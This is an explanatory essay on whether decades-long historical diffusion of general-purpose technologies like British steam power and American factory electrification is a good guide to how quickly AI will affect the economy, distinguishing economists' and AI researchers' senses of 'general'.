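# General-purpose technology in economics and general intelligence in AI: whether slow historical diffusion is a guide to AI

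## Two meanings of "general" and the argument that joins them

In economics, a general-purpose technology is one that many sectors use, that keeps improving, and that makes invention in those sectors more productive. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. In computer science, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, without being rebuilt for each one.

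General-purpose technology and general intelligence are ideas from different fields, but forecasts of AI's effect on the economy involve both. Steam, electricity and computing each took decades to produce large economic gains. Several economists count AI as the newest general-purpose technology and therefore expect it to take decades too. They are describing diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy from first use to deep use in production. Whether the older histories are a good guide to AI's diffusion depends partly on problem-solving, which no steam engine or motor could do, and the shared word "general" makes that difference easy to miss.

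### What economists mean

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), who argued in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth. They gave three criteria and used them to build a formal model of why such technologies arrive slowly.

The first criterion is pervasiveness, which requires that many sectors use the technology as an input. Such a technology usually performs a very basic function. A steam engine supplies rotary motion, which can drive a loom, a saw or a pump. Semiconductors supply binary logic, which can likewise be used whatever the customer makes.

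The technology must also have room to keep improving. The price of a kilobit of computer memory, for example, fell steeply and kept falling, so uses that made no commercial sense in one decade became routine in the next.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's remaining criterion is "innovational complementarities", which means that improvements in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. Electric motors, for example, cut manufacturers' energy bills and let engineers redesign the factory, which was an invention made by the users. A redesigned factory is also a complement, meaning anything else that people must build, learn or change before a technology brings its benefits. Software, skills and rules can all be complements.

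A technology needs more than wide use to count as general-purpose. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Output per hour rose as light bulbs spread. Once nearly everyone had them, productivity stayed at its higher level, but its growth rate fell back. A general-purpose technology has longer-lived effects because it keeps prompting further inventions by its users.

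All three criteria concern what a technology does in an economy, so a technology can meet them all without being able to reason.

### What AI researchers mean

Early AI researchers used "general" in a different sense. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon dated their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* 30 December 1958, and six months later, with J. C. Shaw, they presented the program, the General Problem Solver, at a conference in Paris. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) explains how it worked. Someone first had to state the problem in terms of objects and operators, which turn one object into another. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves, while in a logical proof they are expressions and rules of inference. The program compared its current object with the target, picked out the most important difference,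 and searched for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator could not yet be applied, making it applicable became a smaller problem, which the program tackled in the same way.

Their everyday example is a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can change. The car needs a battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

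The three men called the General Problem Solver general because its methods were separate from any subject matter, so the same methods could serve logic, trigonometry or algebra. This was an achievement, but the program was general in its method more than in its range, because each new subject needed a new set of definitions and rules. Before it could prove anything in symbolic logic, its makers had to supply twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a table of which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. They thought it would not be hard to have the program work out the table for itself.

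Later definitions emphasize range. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) surveyed many existing definitions and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They argue that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until people reworked it.

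They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back observations and a numerical reward. One of their toy environments is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a capable agent will notice after a while and change its guess. For any agent π and environment μ, the agent's value is the reward it can expect to collect in total,

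V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1,

where E is the expected value, rᵢ is the reward in round i, and the cap of 1 keeps environments comparable. The agent's intelligence is the sum of these values over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more. Nothing in the calculation refers to how many people use the agent, or whether anyone does.

The measure is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical score on it, and uses a separate term, "research and technological progress", for turning breakthroughs into widely available technologies. Economists study this second process, and the paper is right to separate the two. No one can compute the score in practice, and benchmarks are an incomplete substitute. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing ones do not cover the full breadth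 of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

In Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework, Morris and colleagues attempted a more usable definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that the framework equates generality with the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen standard of performance. Performance itself is a second axis, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that autonomy is a third and has no bearing on how general a system is.

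OpenAI's Charter gives the best-known definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This could mean that the systems would outperform people if given the work, or that they are already doing the work and outperforming people at it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take it the second way in *AGI is not a milestone*, and object that the definition then describes the state of the world, which no laboratory test of the system could establish. Morris and colleagues chose the first reading. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that the potential to substitute for human labour is enough, and that deployment should not be a criterion, because legal, ethical and safety concerns may keep a capable system out of use. The first reading is better for any question about diffusion, because if AGI had to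 be widely used to count as AGI, there could be no delay between AGI and its wide use to measure.

Both senses can appear within a few lines of each other. In *Our principles*, a statement of OpenAI's aims, Altman (2026) predicts that what people do with AI will dwarf what they could do with steam engines or electricity, then sets the goal of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. The comparison places AI among the economists' general-purpose technologies, while the goal is to distribute a general problem-solver widely. Altman makes no error here, but a reader could easily think he was describing a single property.

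### Neither property brings the other with it

The two properties can occur together or apart, which gives four combinations.

| | A general-purpose technology | Not a general-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **A general problem-solver** | A capable AI system at work in most sectors | A human worker; a capable AI system that has never left its laboratory |
| **Not a general problem-solver** | The electric motor | A single-use tool, such as a bottle opener |

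The electric motor is the clearest example of a technology that was widely used but did not solve problems itself. Nearly every kind of factory used motors, but people decided where to put them and what to do with the floor space.

A human worker, by contrast, has general intelligence but is not a technology. Most people can learn an unfamiliar job, cope when the job changes, and notice when the instructions are wrong.

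If the laboratory system could do most jobs, it might eventually spread, but it might also cost more to run than the people it could replace, or its owner or a regulator might withhold it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) is useful here because it grades an agent's generality separately from its efficacy, meaning its power to affect its surroundings. A system that can only observe gets the lowest grade for efficacy in any environment, however many tasks it has mastered. A general problem-solver therefore has the potential for wide use almost by definition, but actual wide use may come soon, late or never.

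### The argument from past technologies

The best compact statement of the case for slow diffusion is a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*. (GPT here stands for general-purpose technology, not OpenAI's models of that name.) Hanson worked as an AI researcher until 1993 and, by his own account, believed the hype of that period. He counts four booms in share prices and in enthusiasm for automation since 1900, including the present one, which he expects to end like the others. He does not number the steps of his argument, but in order they are roughly as follows.

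1. Steam, electricity and personal computers were general-purpose technologies, and each took decades to have a large, wide impact.
2. They took decades because firms had to reorganise their processes and build complementary capital before they could extract much value.
3. AI is a general-purpose technology.
4. AI will need reorganisation and complementary capital too, and these will take about as long to supply as they did before.
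5. So AI will take decades to have a large impact.

The shorter of the two arguments in this list goes straight from premises 1 and 3 to the conclusion. It treats the older technologies as a reference class, which is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar to the present one, and takes a base rate from them. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across the class, and here it is "decades". This kind of argument doesn't need a theory to explain the delay. Hanson relies on this when he says that he isn't following the technical details of AI this time and doesn't need to in order to see the big picture.

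The longer argument uses premises 2 and 4. It explains why past diffusion was slow, then claims that the same cause still operates. This version is stronger, since a handful of past cases gives little support for a forecast if nobody can explain why they were slow. But it is also easier to challenge, because premise 4 is a claim about AI in particular, and the technical details Hanson sets aside may be relevant to it.

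DeLong (2025), in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* (MAMLM is his shorthand for modern machine-learning models), reaches a similar conclusion by looking at technologies "from steam to silicon". He expects a series of small, cumulative changes, provided people have the patience and "the institutional imagination" to see them through. If a shortage of imagination about how to organise work around a technology holds it back, a forecaster should ask where that imagination will come from for AI.

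Hanson's conclusion also depends on what counts as large. He grants that millions of people already pay roughly $10 a month for language models, but he means something big enough for "noticeable effects on key GDP growth or workforce participation stats". This standard is demanding and somewhat blunt, since AI could overturn an entire profession without moving either figure much. He also does not put a number on "noticeable".

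*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* collected forecasts of both yardsticks for the United States from academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, against typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Each group also expected labour force participation to fall slightly, by about as much as demographic change alone would produce, so a modest effect of AI on participation would be hard to detect.

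In the same study, economists also forecast what would happen under rapid progress, with AI systems surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), they expected growth to rise from a 2025 baseline of 2.4% to 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, and labor force participation to fall from 62.6% to 59% and then 55%. These are guesses about a hypothetical, and the respondents were least certain about this scenario. Still, growth almost a percentage point higher by 2030 would surely be noticeable. When asked to assume a general problem-solver, or something close to one, these economists expected it to affect the economy within years rather than decades. They did not expect explosive growth, since the rate hardly changes in the twenty years after 2030.

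### Where the two senses can be confused

The step from premise 3 to premise 4 is the dangerous one. Premise 3 uses "general" in the economists' sense, so the evidence for it should concern use, improvement and further invention. It has many supporters, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* would treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. Baily and colleagues are more cautious about generative AI and leave its effect on productivity open.

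Someone might accept premise 3 because chatbots can write a contract, debug a program and plan a holiday. But that range of abilities is evidence of generality in the AI sense, and it might make premise 4 false. When factories electrified, engineers and managers had to work out the new layouts themselves, because the electric motor could do none of that work. If AI can do part of this kind of work, the complements may arrive sooner than they used to. The evidence that persuades people to put AI in the reference class may therefore be a reason to doubt that it will behave like the other technologies in that class.

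Hanson comes close to this ambiguity when he writes that the details of these technologies' future applications are hard to predict because the technologies "are general". He is using the word in the economists' sense, and in that sense he is right, since nobody in the early days of electricity could have listed its uses. But this does not mean that a forecaster can ignore what the technology can do.

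People make the opposite mistake at least as often. They infer from a system's ability to solve almost any problem that every industry will soon be using it, and overlook everything that separates the laboratory system from the one at work in most sectors.

Hanson's one exchange with an opponent, Andrew McAfee, does not settle the matter. McAfee accepts that steam and electricity took decades but expects generative AI to be quicker, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes a lot more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. This is a good reply, because easy access speeds up first use but not necessarily deep use in production. But neither man considers whether AI might help to build its own complements. A reader commenting below the post suggests that AI might one day be smart enough to do some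 of the re-engineering of business processes itself, but thinks that day is a long way off. Premise 4 depends heavily on how far off it is, and we cannot work that out from the history of steam engines.

### Four causes of delay

The history can give a better idea of what caused the delays. Several different obstacles may have contributed to the decades of waiting, and a general problem-solver would not affect them all equally. This reference uses its own classification of four causes of delay.

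The technology may be immature. Early versions are often too weak, expensive or unreliable for most of the uses the technology later becomes known for, so potential buyers are sensible to wait. A general problem-solver could shorten this wait if the missing improvements depend on research and design, but it would help less if they depend on slow physical trials.

Diffusion may be slow because firms own durable equipment that does not yet need replacing. A firm with a sound engine that will last another fifteen years has good reason to keep it, even when a better one is on sale. Intelligence does not make the old engine wear out faster. It might still speed replacement indirectly, because a better design for the new plant makes keeping the old one more costly.

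Diffusion may be slow because complements still need to be invented or learned. This is the cause in Hanson's second premise, and the two senses of "general" bear most directly on it. A capable machine might invent them, since designing a new factory layout or writing new software is problem-solving. But a workforce has to learn to use them, unless the machine takes over the work as well.

Regulators, courts, professional bodies and trade unions can delay or block a technology that works well, sometimes for good reasons. A general problem-solver could prepare the safety case for a new drug or machine, but regulators would still decide whether to approve it, and a more capable system might well face closer scrutiny.

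For each case, historical or recent, we should ask which of these causes produced the delay and whether a capable general problem-solver would have removed it. The answer will often be mixed, because the causes interact. A factory owner in 1900 may have kept an old steam engine because it was still in good condition, or because nobody had shown him a factory layout that would make scrapping it worthwhile. His accounts would show the same decision either way, but a machine that solved problems could have changed his mind only in the second case.

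## Steam power in Britain, 1712 to 1870

Steam is the oldest of the three technologies in Hanson's argument and was the slowest to pay off. Thomas Newcomen built his engine in 1712, but steam did not overtake water as a source of power in Britain until after 1830, and its largest contribution to economic growth came after 1850. Hanson attributes such delays to firms' need to reorganise and build complementary capital. A simpler and better explanation for steam's delay, at least before 1830, is that the engine burned too much coal to be worth buying for most purposes.

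### The engine and its fuel

Newcomen's engine was a pump. Steam filled a cylinder, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed a piston down into the cylinder, and a rocking beam turned this into an upward pull on a pump rod. The cold water also chilled the cylinder, so every stroke used steam just to reheat it.

The usual measure of an engine's efficiency is the coal it burns to deliver one horsepower for one hour. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts puts Newcomen engines at about 30 pounds. The engineer John Smeaton's 1769 assessment of fifteen engines at Newcastle gives a similar figure. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* reports that they raised an average of 5.59 million pounds of water one foot per bushel of coal. One horsepower-hour is 1.98 million foot-pounds, so if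 a bushel of coal weighed between 84 and 94 pounds, the engines burned 30 to 33 pounds per horsepower-hour.

At that rate a 20-horsepower engine running day and night would burn more than six tons of coal a day. A colliery could afford this because coal at the pit cost it next to nothing (Bottomley, *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, 2024). Elsewhere the work had to be valuable enough to cover the fuel bill. It was valuable enough in the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, but their coal came by sea from South Wales and the government taxed it. According to the treatise, the duty alone came to nearly £350 a year for each engine, and many mine owners hesitated to install one. *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) found that over the first three-quarters of the eighteenth century Newcomen engines came to dominate colliery drainage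 but were rare outside mining and ironmaking. Mill owners also avoided them because their motion was too irregular to drive other machinery, while a waterwheel turned smoothly (Merchants and Mechanics, *The Steam Engine*, 2018).

In 1769 James Watt patented a way to condense the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. From the 1780s engine builders adapted more and more engines to turn a shaft and so drive machinery.

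The next large saving in coal came when Cornish engineers let high-pressure steam expand against the piston and then condensed it. High pressure alone did not save coal. The engines that Richard Trevithick built around 1800 were compact and cheap, but they released their steam into the air after each stroke and burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, as Nuvolari notes in *The theory and practice of steam engineering in Britain and France, 1800-1850*.

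| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|
| Newcomen, before Watt | about 30 lb |
| Newcomen, as improved by Smeaton | 17.6 lb |
| Watt | 8.8 to 12.5 lb |
| High pressure, mid-19th century | 5 lb |
| Very high pressure, early 20th century | 2 lb |

Smeaton measured 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour for Watt's engine, while Crafts gives 12.5. The figures may differ because Smeaton's is for a good engine and Crafts's is for a typical one. According to the treatise, seventeen Watt engines at work in Cornwall in 1793 averaged 19.6 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, which works out at 8.5 to 9.5 pounds per horsepower-hour.

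### How far steam spread

John Kanefsky has spent decades compiling a list of every steam engine built in Britain before 1801. In *Steam Engine Building in the Eighteenth Century*, he reports that the list now has more than 2,500 entries, though for many of them he knows only the place and the industry. His estimates of total horsepower, which Crafts uses, show how long water supplied more power than steam.

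| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Steam's share of all power, including wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |

In 1830, when steam supplied about as much power as water in Britain, steam engines made up only about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. Crafts reports that as late as 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

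The figure for 1870 is probably too low. It rests partly on the Factory Returns, reports by government inspectors that covered only textile mills until 1860 and remained incomplete afterwards. Bottomley checked them against newspapers, trade directories and engine makers' registers for one county, Suffolk. The inspectors had recorded three engines there in 1850, and he found 66. For 1870 he found nearly three times the horsepower they had recorded. Assuming the inspectors missed the same share of steam power in manufacturing across the country, he estimates steam capacity in 1870 at 3.3 million horsepower, 60% above Kanefsky's figure.

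One farming county is a weak basis for a national total, although Bottomley chose his assumptions to err on the low side. Still, his revision does not move the start of steam's rise much earlier. Even with his more thorough search, he could document only 16 engines in all of Suffolk in 1837.

### Steam's contribution to growth

Growth accounting splits growth in output per worker into two parts. One part comes from giving each worker more equipment. The remainder, total factor productivity growth, comes from getting more out of the same labour and equipment. To find what one technology contributed, an economist multiplies the growth in that technology's equipment per worker by the equipment's share of national income, then adds the efficiency gains in supplying the technology's services, weighted by the size of those services relative to the economy.

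Crafts estimated that stationary steam engines added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in British output per worker between 1870 and 1910. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and income from the engines was 2.2% of national income, so extra equipment contributed 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 points a year. He measured the gain from efficiency by the fall in the cost of power. In 1900 prices, one horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Saving £3.90 on each of 9.66 million horsepower comes to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP, which adds roughly 0.05 points a year when spread over forty years.

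He did the same for railways and steamships. The table gives each one's contribution to the growth of output per worker, in percentage points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

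Between 1780 and 1831 the British economy grew by about 1.7% a year, and steam accounted for almost none of that growth. Even in the decades when its contribution peaked, steam was one of several sources of growth, and well over half of its contribution came from railways rather than factory engines.

Crafts puts the lag between Watt's engine and steam's major impact at about 80 years, roughly twice the lag he gives for electricity. A forecaster who uses this figure is choosing to count from Watt. The lag is nearly 140 years if counted from Newcomen's engine, and only a few decades if counted from the first good high-pressure engines. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, point out that general-purpose technologies start out crude, with few uses, and that nobody can identify the moment when one becomes general-purpose.

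The method also leaves out spillovers, which are gains that steam made possible in other activities without its owners being paid for them. The Corliss engine, a later design, ran so evenly that it may have helped manufacturers build bigger factories and cluster in cities, and steamships let countries specialise in what they made best. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850, because canals had built up Birmingham and Manchester before the railways came and inventors had developed the main textile machines for other kinds of power. He expects they were larger after 1850, in which case including them would raise the late peak without changing its timing.

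As Crafts points out, the estimates also do not measure how much slower Britain would have grown without steam. Some of the money spent on engines and railways would have gone into something else.

Bottomley has a more basic objection. Calculations of what steam saved usually assume that wind or water could have done the same job at a higher price, but often they could not. In 1858, advisers to the market town of Bury St Edmunds reported that its river did not fall steeply enough to pump a piped water supply, though the job needed only about eight horsepower. London's sewage works needed over 2,500 horsepower, when a better-than-average waterwheel supplied 40. This objection is strong against earlier studies that compared steam with water. It is weaker against Crafts, who compared each generation of engines with the one before, but his figures still measure what power cost rather than what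 a town would have lost without it. Raising the estimate for stationary engines in 1850–70 by 60% to account for Bottomley's extra horsepower would take it from 0.12 to about 0.19, which is still modest.

### An immature engine or slow adopters?

Watt's engine spread very fast in Cornwall, where it plainly paid because it used around 75% less fuel than Newcomen's and the mines had no local coal. The first one started work there in 1778. By 1783, according to Cornish Mining's *Engines and Steam Technologies*, the county had 21 of them and only one Newcomen engine still running. Mine owners had replaced almost all their old engines in five years, which suggests that conservative owners were not the main obstacle to the spread of steam power.

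*Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) describes how Lancashire's cotton mills kept buying Watt's low-pressure engines even though the more efficient Cornish high-pressure engine was well known to engineers. Crafts's explanation is more convincing than the apathy that some engineers blamed at the time. Coal was much cheaper in Lancashire, so saving it was worth less, while the Cornish engine cost more to install and was not reliable enough for textile machinery. High-pressure engines became economical in the mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

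In a typical Lancashire mill, one horsepower of steam cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870 it had fallen to £8, and national steam horsepower had risen more than twelvefold. Mill owners had good reason to stay with water before then. *Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* finds that water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the 18th and 19th centuries, although by the 1840s the best engines had made the difference trivial.

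The link between efficiency and use is even clearer at sea. Early steamships burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. By the early 1850s the typical figure was 5 pounds, but a ship bound for the Pacific still had to fill most of its hold with coal or keep stopping for more. Technics History's *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) concludes that such a ship could not compete with sail. Consumption had halved again by 1870, when the farthest a steamship could travel profitably was about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamships could trade profitably between Britain and the Far East.

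Suffolk complicates this account. Steam capacity there doubled every six or seven years after 1837, before high-pressure engines were common in industry. Bottomley tentatively attributes this growth to cheaper coal, which resulted from improved coastal shipping and a large new dock that opened in Ipswich in 1842. An engine's fuel bill depends on both the amount of coal it burns and the price of coal, so cheaper transport could reduce the bill as much as a more efficient engine could. On this explanation, adopters were again not to blame for the delay, since they bought engines once doing so was profitable. But part of the delay came from the lack of a complement, cheap coal transport, rather than from the engine itself.

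Railways were a far bigger complement, and steam's contribution could not peak until Britain had built them. Long-distance steamships likewise needed lighter hulls made of cheap, high-quality steel, which became available only by the 1880s.

The other two causes seem to have mattered less. Steam engines did last a long time. A brewery in Bury St Edmunds installed one in 1836 and ran it until 1926. But water power grew until 1870, which means that owners were still choosing to build new waterwheels, rather than just waiting for old ones to wear out.

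Institutions held back steam power in some cases. The coal duty made Newcomen's engine uneconomic for many Cornish mines, and Watt's firm strictly enforced his patent until it expired in 1800. Cornish mines still bought Watt's engines, but the patent may have discouraged others from improving on them. In *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, Nuvolari (2001) uses the example of the Cornish pumping engine to argue that the free exchange of technical information between rival firms was a crucial source of innovation.

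### What faster research would have changed

Crafts attributes the long delay to the time it took to understand what steam could do when science and technology were "relatively primitive". If he is right, faster engineering research would have removed much of the delay. Cornish engineers were using high-pressure steam early in the 19th century, but the theory of heat did not explain why it saved coal until about 1850, and engineers elsewhere put much greater effort into it only after that. A capable problem-solver might have supplied the theory decades earlier. It might also have thought of the separate condenser, which is simple in hindsight but came 57 years after Newcomen's engine.

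Improving steam engines took manufacturing skill as well as better ideas. High-pressure engines needed boilers that did not burst, so engineers had to learn to design them and ironworkers had to learn to make them. Nine years passed between Watt's patent and his first engine in Cornwall.

Research would have sped up construction least. Britain opened its first major railway in 1830 and had about 7,000 miles of track by the early 1850s, when railway capital was approaching 30% of annual GDP. This was extremely quick for the time, but it still took two decades. A perfect locomotive design in 1800 would have let the work start sooner, but people would still have had to dig the cuttings and lay the rails.

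## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1920s

Hanson's explanation for slow diffusion, that firms had to reorganise and build complementary capital, fits electricity much better than steam. Frank Sprague introduced the first reliable and efficient motors of more than one horsepower in 1885, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. For most of that time, a factory owner could buy a motor that worked, but to get much out of it he also needed a different kind of factory, machine tools designed for motors, and cheap electricity. Engineers had to work out some of this, and the rest only had to be built.

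### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) used engineers' reports from the period to trace how manufacturers moved power around their buildings. Before electricity, a single steam engine or waterwheel usually drove every machine in the factory. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked each line shaft to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from these down to the machines.

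This arrangement required machines to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. In multi-storey factories, belts carried power upward through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through these holes, so some owners enclosed the belts in costly towers. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and by contemporary estimates turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

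The earliest electric factories kept the existing system of shafts and belts and changed only what turned the shafts. The Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut used electricity to get cheap power from a dam upriver. Its motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts.

Group drive went further by giving each group of machines its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, or roughly 120 feet each. A manager could run one department overtime without turning every shaft in the plant, and departments no longer had to line up with a central engine. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to serve with belts from a single shaft.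 Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%.

Unit drive did away with the shafts and put a motor on each machine. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the factory without doubling back. With the space overhead clear, they could use travelling cranes anywhere in the plant and let in more light. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so buildings could be cheaper. But unit drive needed far more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. A shared motor could have less capacity than the separate motors combined, since the machines in a group rarely all worked at full power at once.

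Electric drive was worth much more to manufacturers for the extra output than for the energy it saved. Devine puts the cost of fuel or bought electricity at between 0.5% and 3% of production costs, and the whole cost of driving the machinery at perhaps 5%. Even halving that 5% would have lowered total costs by only 2.5%. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. A gain of that size would have cut the cost of labour and plant per unit of output by between a sixth and a quarter. But the reports came from manufacturers who had electrified and chose to talk about it at engineers' meetings, so their results were probably better than average.

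### How fast motors spread

*An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine) has the clearest figures on the power available to drive machinery in American factories. The steam column leaves out engines that ran generators.

| Year | Electric motors (million horsepower) | Steam engines driving machines directly (million horsepower) | Motors' share of all drive capacity |
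|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 5% |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 12.0 | 25% |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 11.5 | 53% |
| 1929 | 33.8 | 6.9 | 78% |

These shares measure installed capacity, so they exaggerate how much of the work motors did by the 1920s, when unit drive had multiplied the number of motors. They also combine all three ways of using a motor, and nobody collected comprehensive data on which kind of drive factories had. Devine infers from textbooks and engineering debates that unit drive became the most common only after the First World War. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many jobs.

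According to the steam column, manufacturers added four million horsepower of steam engines to drive machines directly between 1899 and 1909, almost as much as they added in motors. Many of them had therefore considered both technologies and bought steam, rather than simply waiting for their old engines to wear out.

The price of electricity helps explain why. In 1891 a common charge for running a motor was $6 per horsepower per month, which Devine converts to about 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. This was a good price for a small workshop, because a steam engine of five to ten horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. A large factory's engine could burn as little as 1.5 pounds, and at that rate steam remained cheaper unless the factory could get low-cost power from a river.

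Large manufacturers who wanted electric drive often generated their own power. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity made on site. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the turning point to 1914–17, when the rates that regional utilities charged fell substantially in real terms. Utilities could charge less because they had replaced steam engines with large steam turbines and connected more customers to each power station. By 1919, 57% of motor capacity ran on bought electricity.

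### Paul David's argument

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of a technology whose benefits arrive late. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he tried to explain why productivity growth in his own time was so disappointing despite rapid innovation in electronics, and he looked for a precedent in the age of the dynamo, or electric generator.

David wanted to explain total factor productivity growth in manufacturing. David and Wright put it at below 1% a year for about thirty years before 1919 and above 5% from 1919 to 1929. According to an unsigned online summary of the 1990 paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, he compared industries and found that those that had installed more motor capacity also had a larger rise in productivity growth. On this basis he attributed about half of the acceleration, or 2.5 percentage points a year, to motors.

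Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, describes the result in terms of growth rather than acceleration, saying that David and a later team credited electrification with a quarter to a half of productivity growth in the 1920s. The difference hardly matters here because growth had been so slow beforehand that nearly all the growth of the 1920s was acceleration.

David argues that manufacturers kept their old factories, even though electric ones were much better, mainly because the old ones still worked. The owner of a steam-powered mill had already paid for the building and the engine, so keeping them cost him only fuel, labour and repairs. A new electric factory was worth building only if its savings on these running costs covered the cost of construction, and often they did not. The first modern electric factories therefore appeared in industries such as tobacco, fabricated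 metals and transport equipment, where demand was booming and firms had to build anyway.

Owners of older plants often compromised by adding group drive to the existing shafts. This could lower measured productivity, because the old equipment stayed in place as spare capacity and the factory had more capital per unit of output. The larger savings required a new building and someone who knew how to design it. Architects and electrical engineers learned this on the job, so how fast they learned depended on how much was being built. Rivals soon picked up what a firm had learned, so each firm had less reason to invest in learning.

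This is a persuasive account of why owners were slow to rebuild, but the figure of one half is much less certain. A booming industry would have built new factories anyway, and would have got motors, cranes, new machine tools and younger managers at the same time. Comparing industries therefore cannot easily show which of these changes raised productivity.

In their later paper, David and Wright themselves call a purely technological explanation inadequate and add a change in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to the general price level, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, kept workers longer, and had a stronger reason to save labour. Unit drive let them do so by reducing the work of moving materials. Damron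 cites an estimate from the period that this work accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill.

David and Wright also show that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause that affected all of manufacturing. Cheap electricity is a good candidate, but expensive labour is another, and the two arrived within a few years of each other.

### Evidence from counties and individual factories

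More recent studies use data from below the national level, and their results do not entirely fit David's account. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compared the same industries across counties and found that electricity brought gains in output per worker that were "rapid and long-lasting, in contrast with established narratives". Cheaper energy from hydroelectric plants explains part of the gain, but the study also found that firms changed their production processes fairly quickly. Productivity rose without much change in employment where firms were initially large, while both output and employment grew where firms were small.

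Damron studied individual factories, using reports that North Carolina manufacturers made to the state between 1905 and 1926. His cotton industry records cover 714 mills. In 1905, 5% of them used electricity and 82% used steam. By 1926, 83% used electricity and 17% used steam. Productive mills might have been more likely to electrify, so he followed each mill over time, which removes the effect of any advantage that stayed constant. Mills that electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

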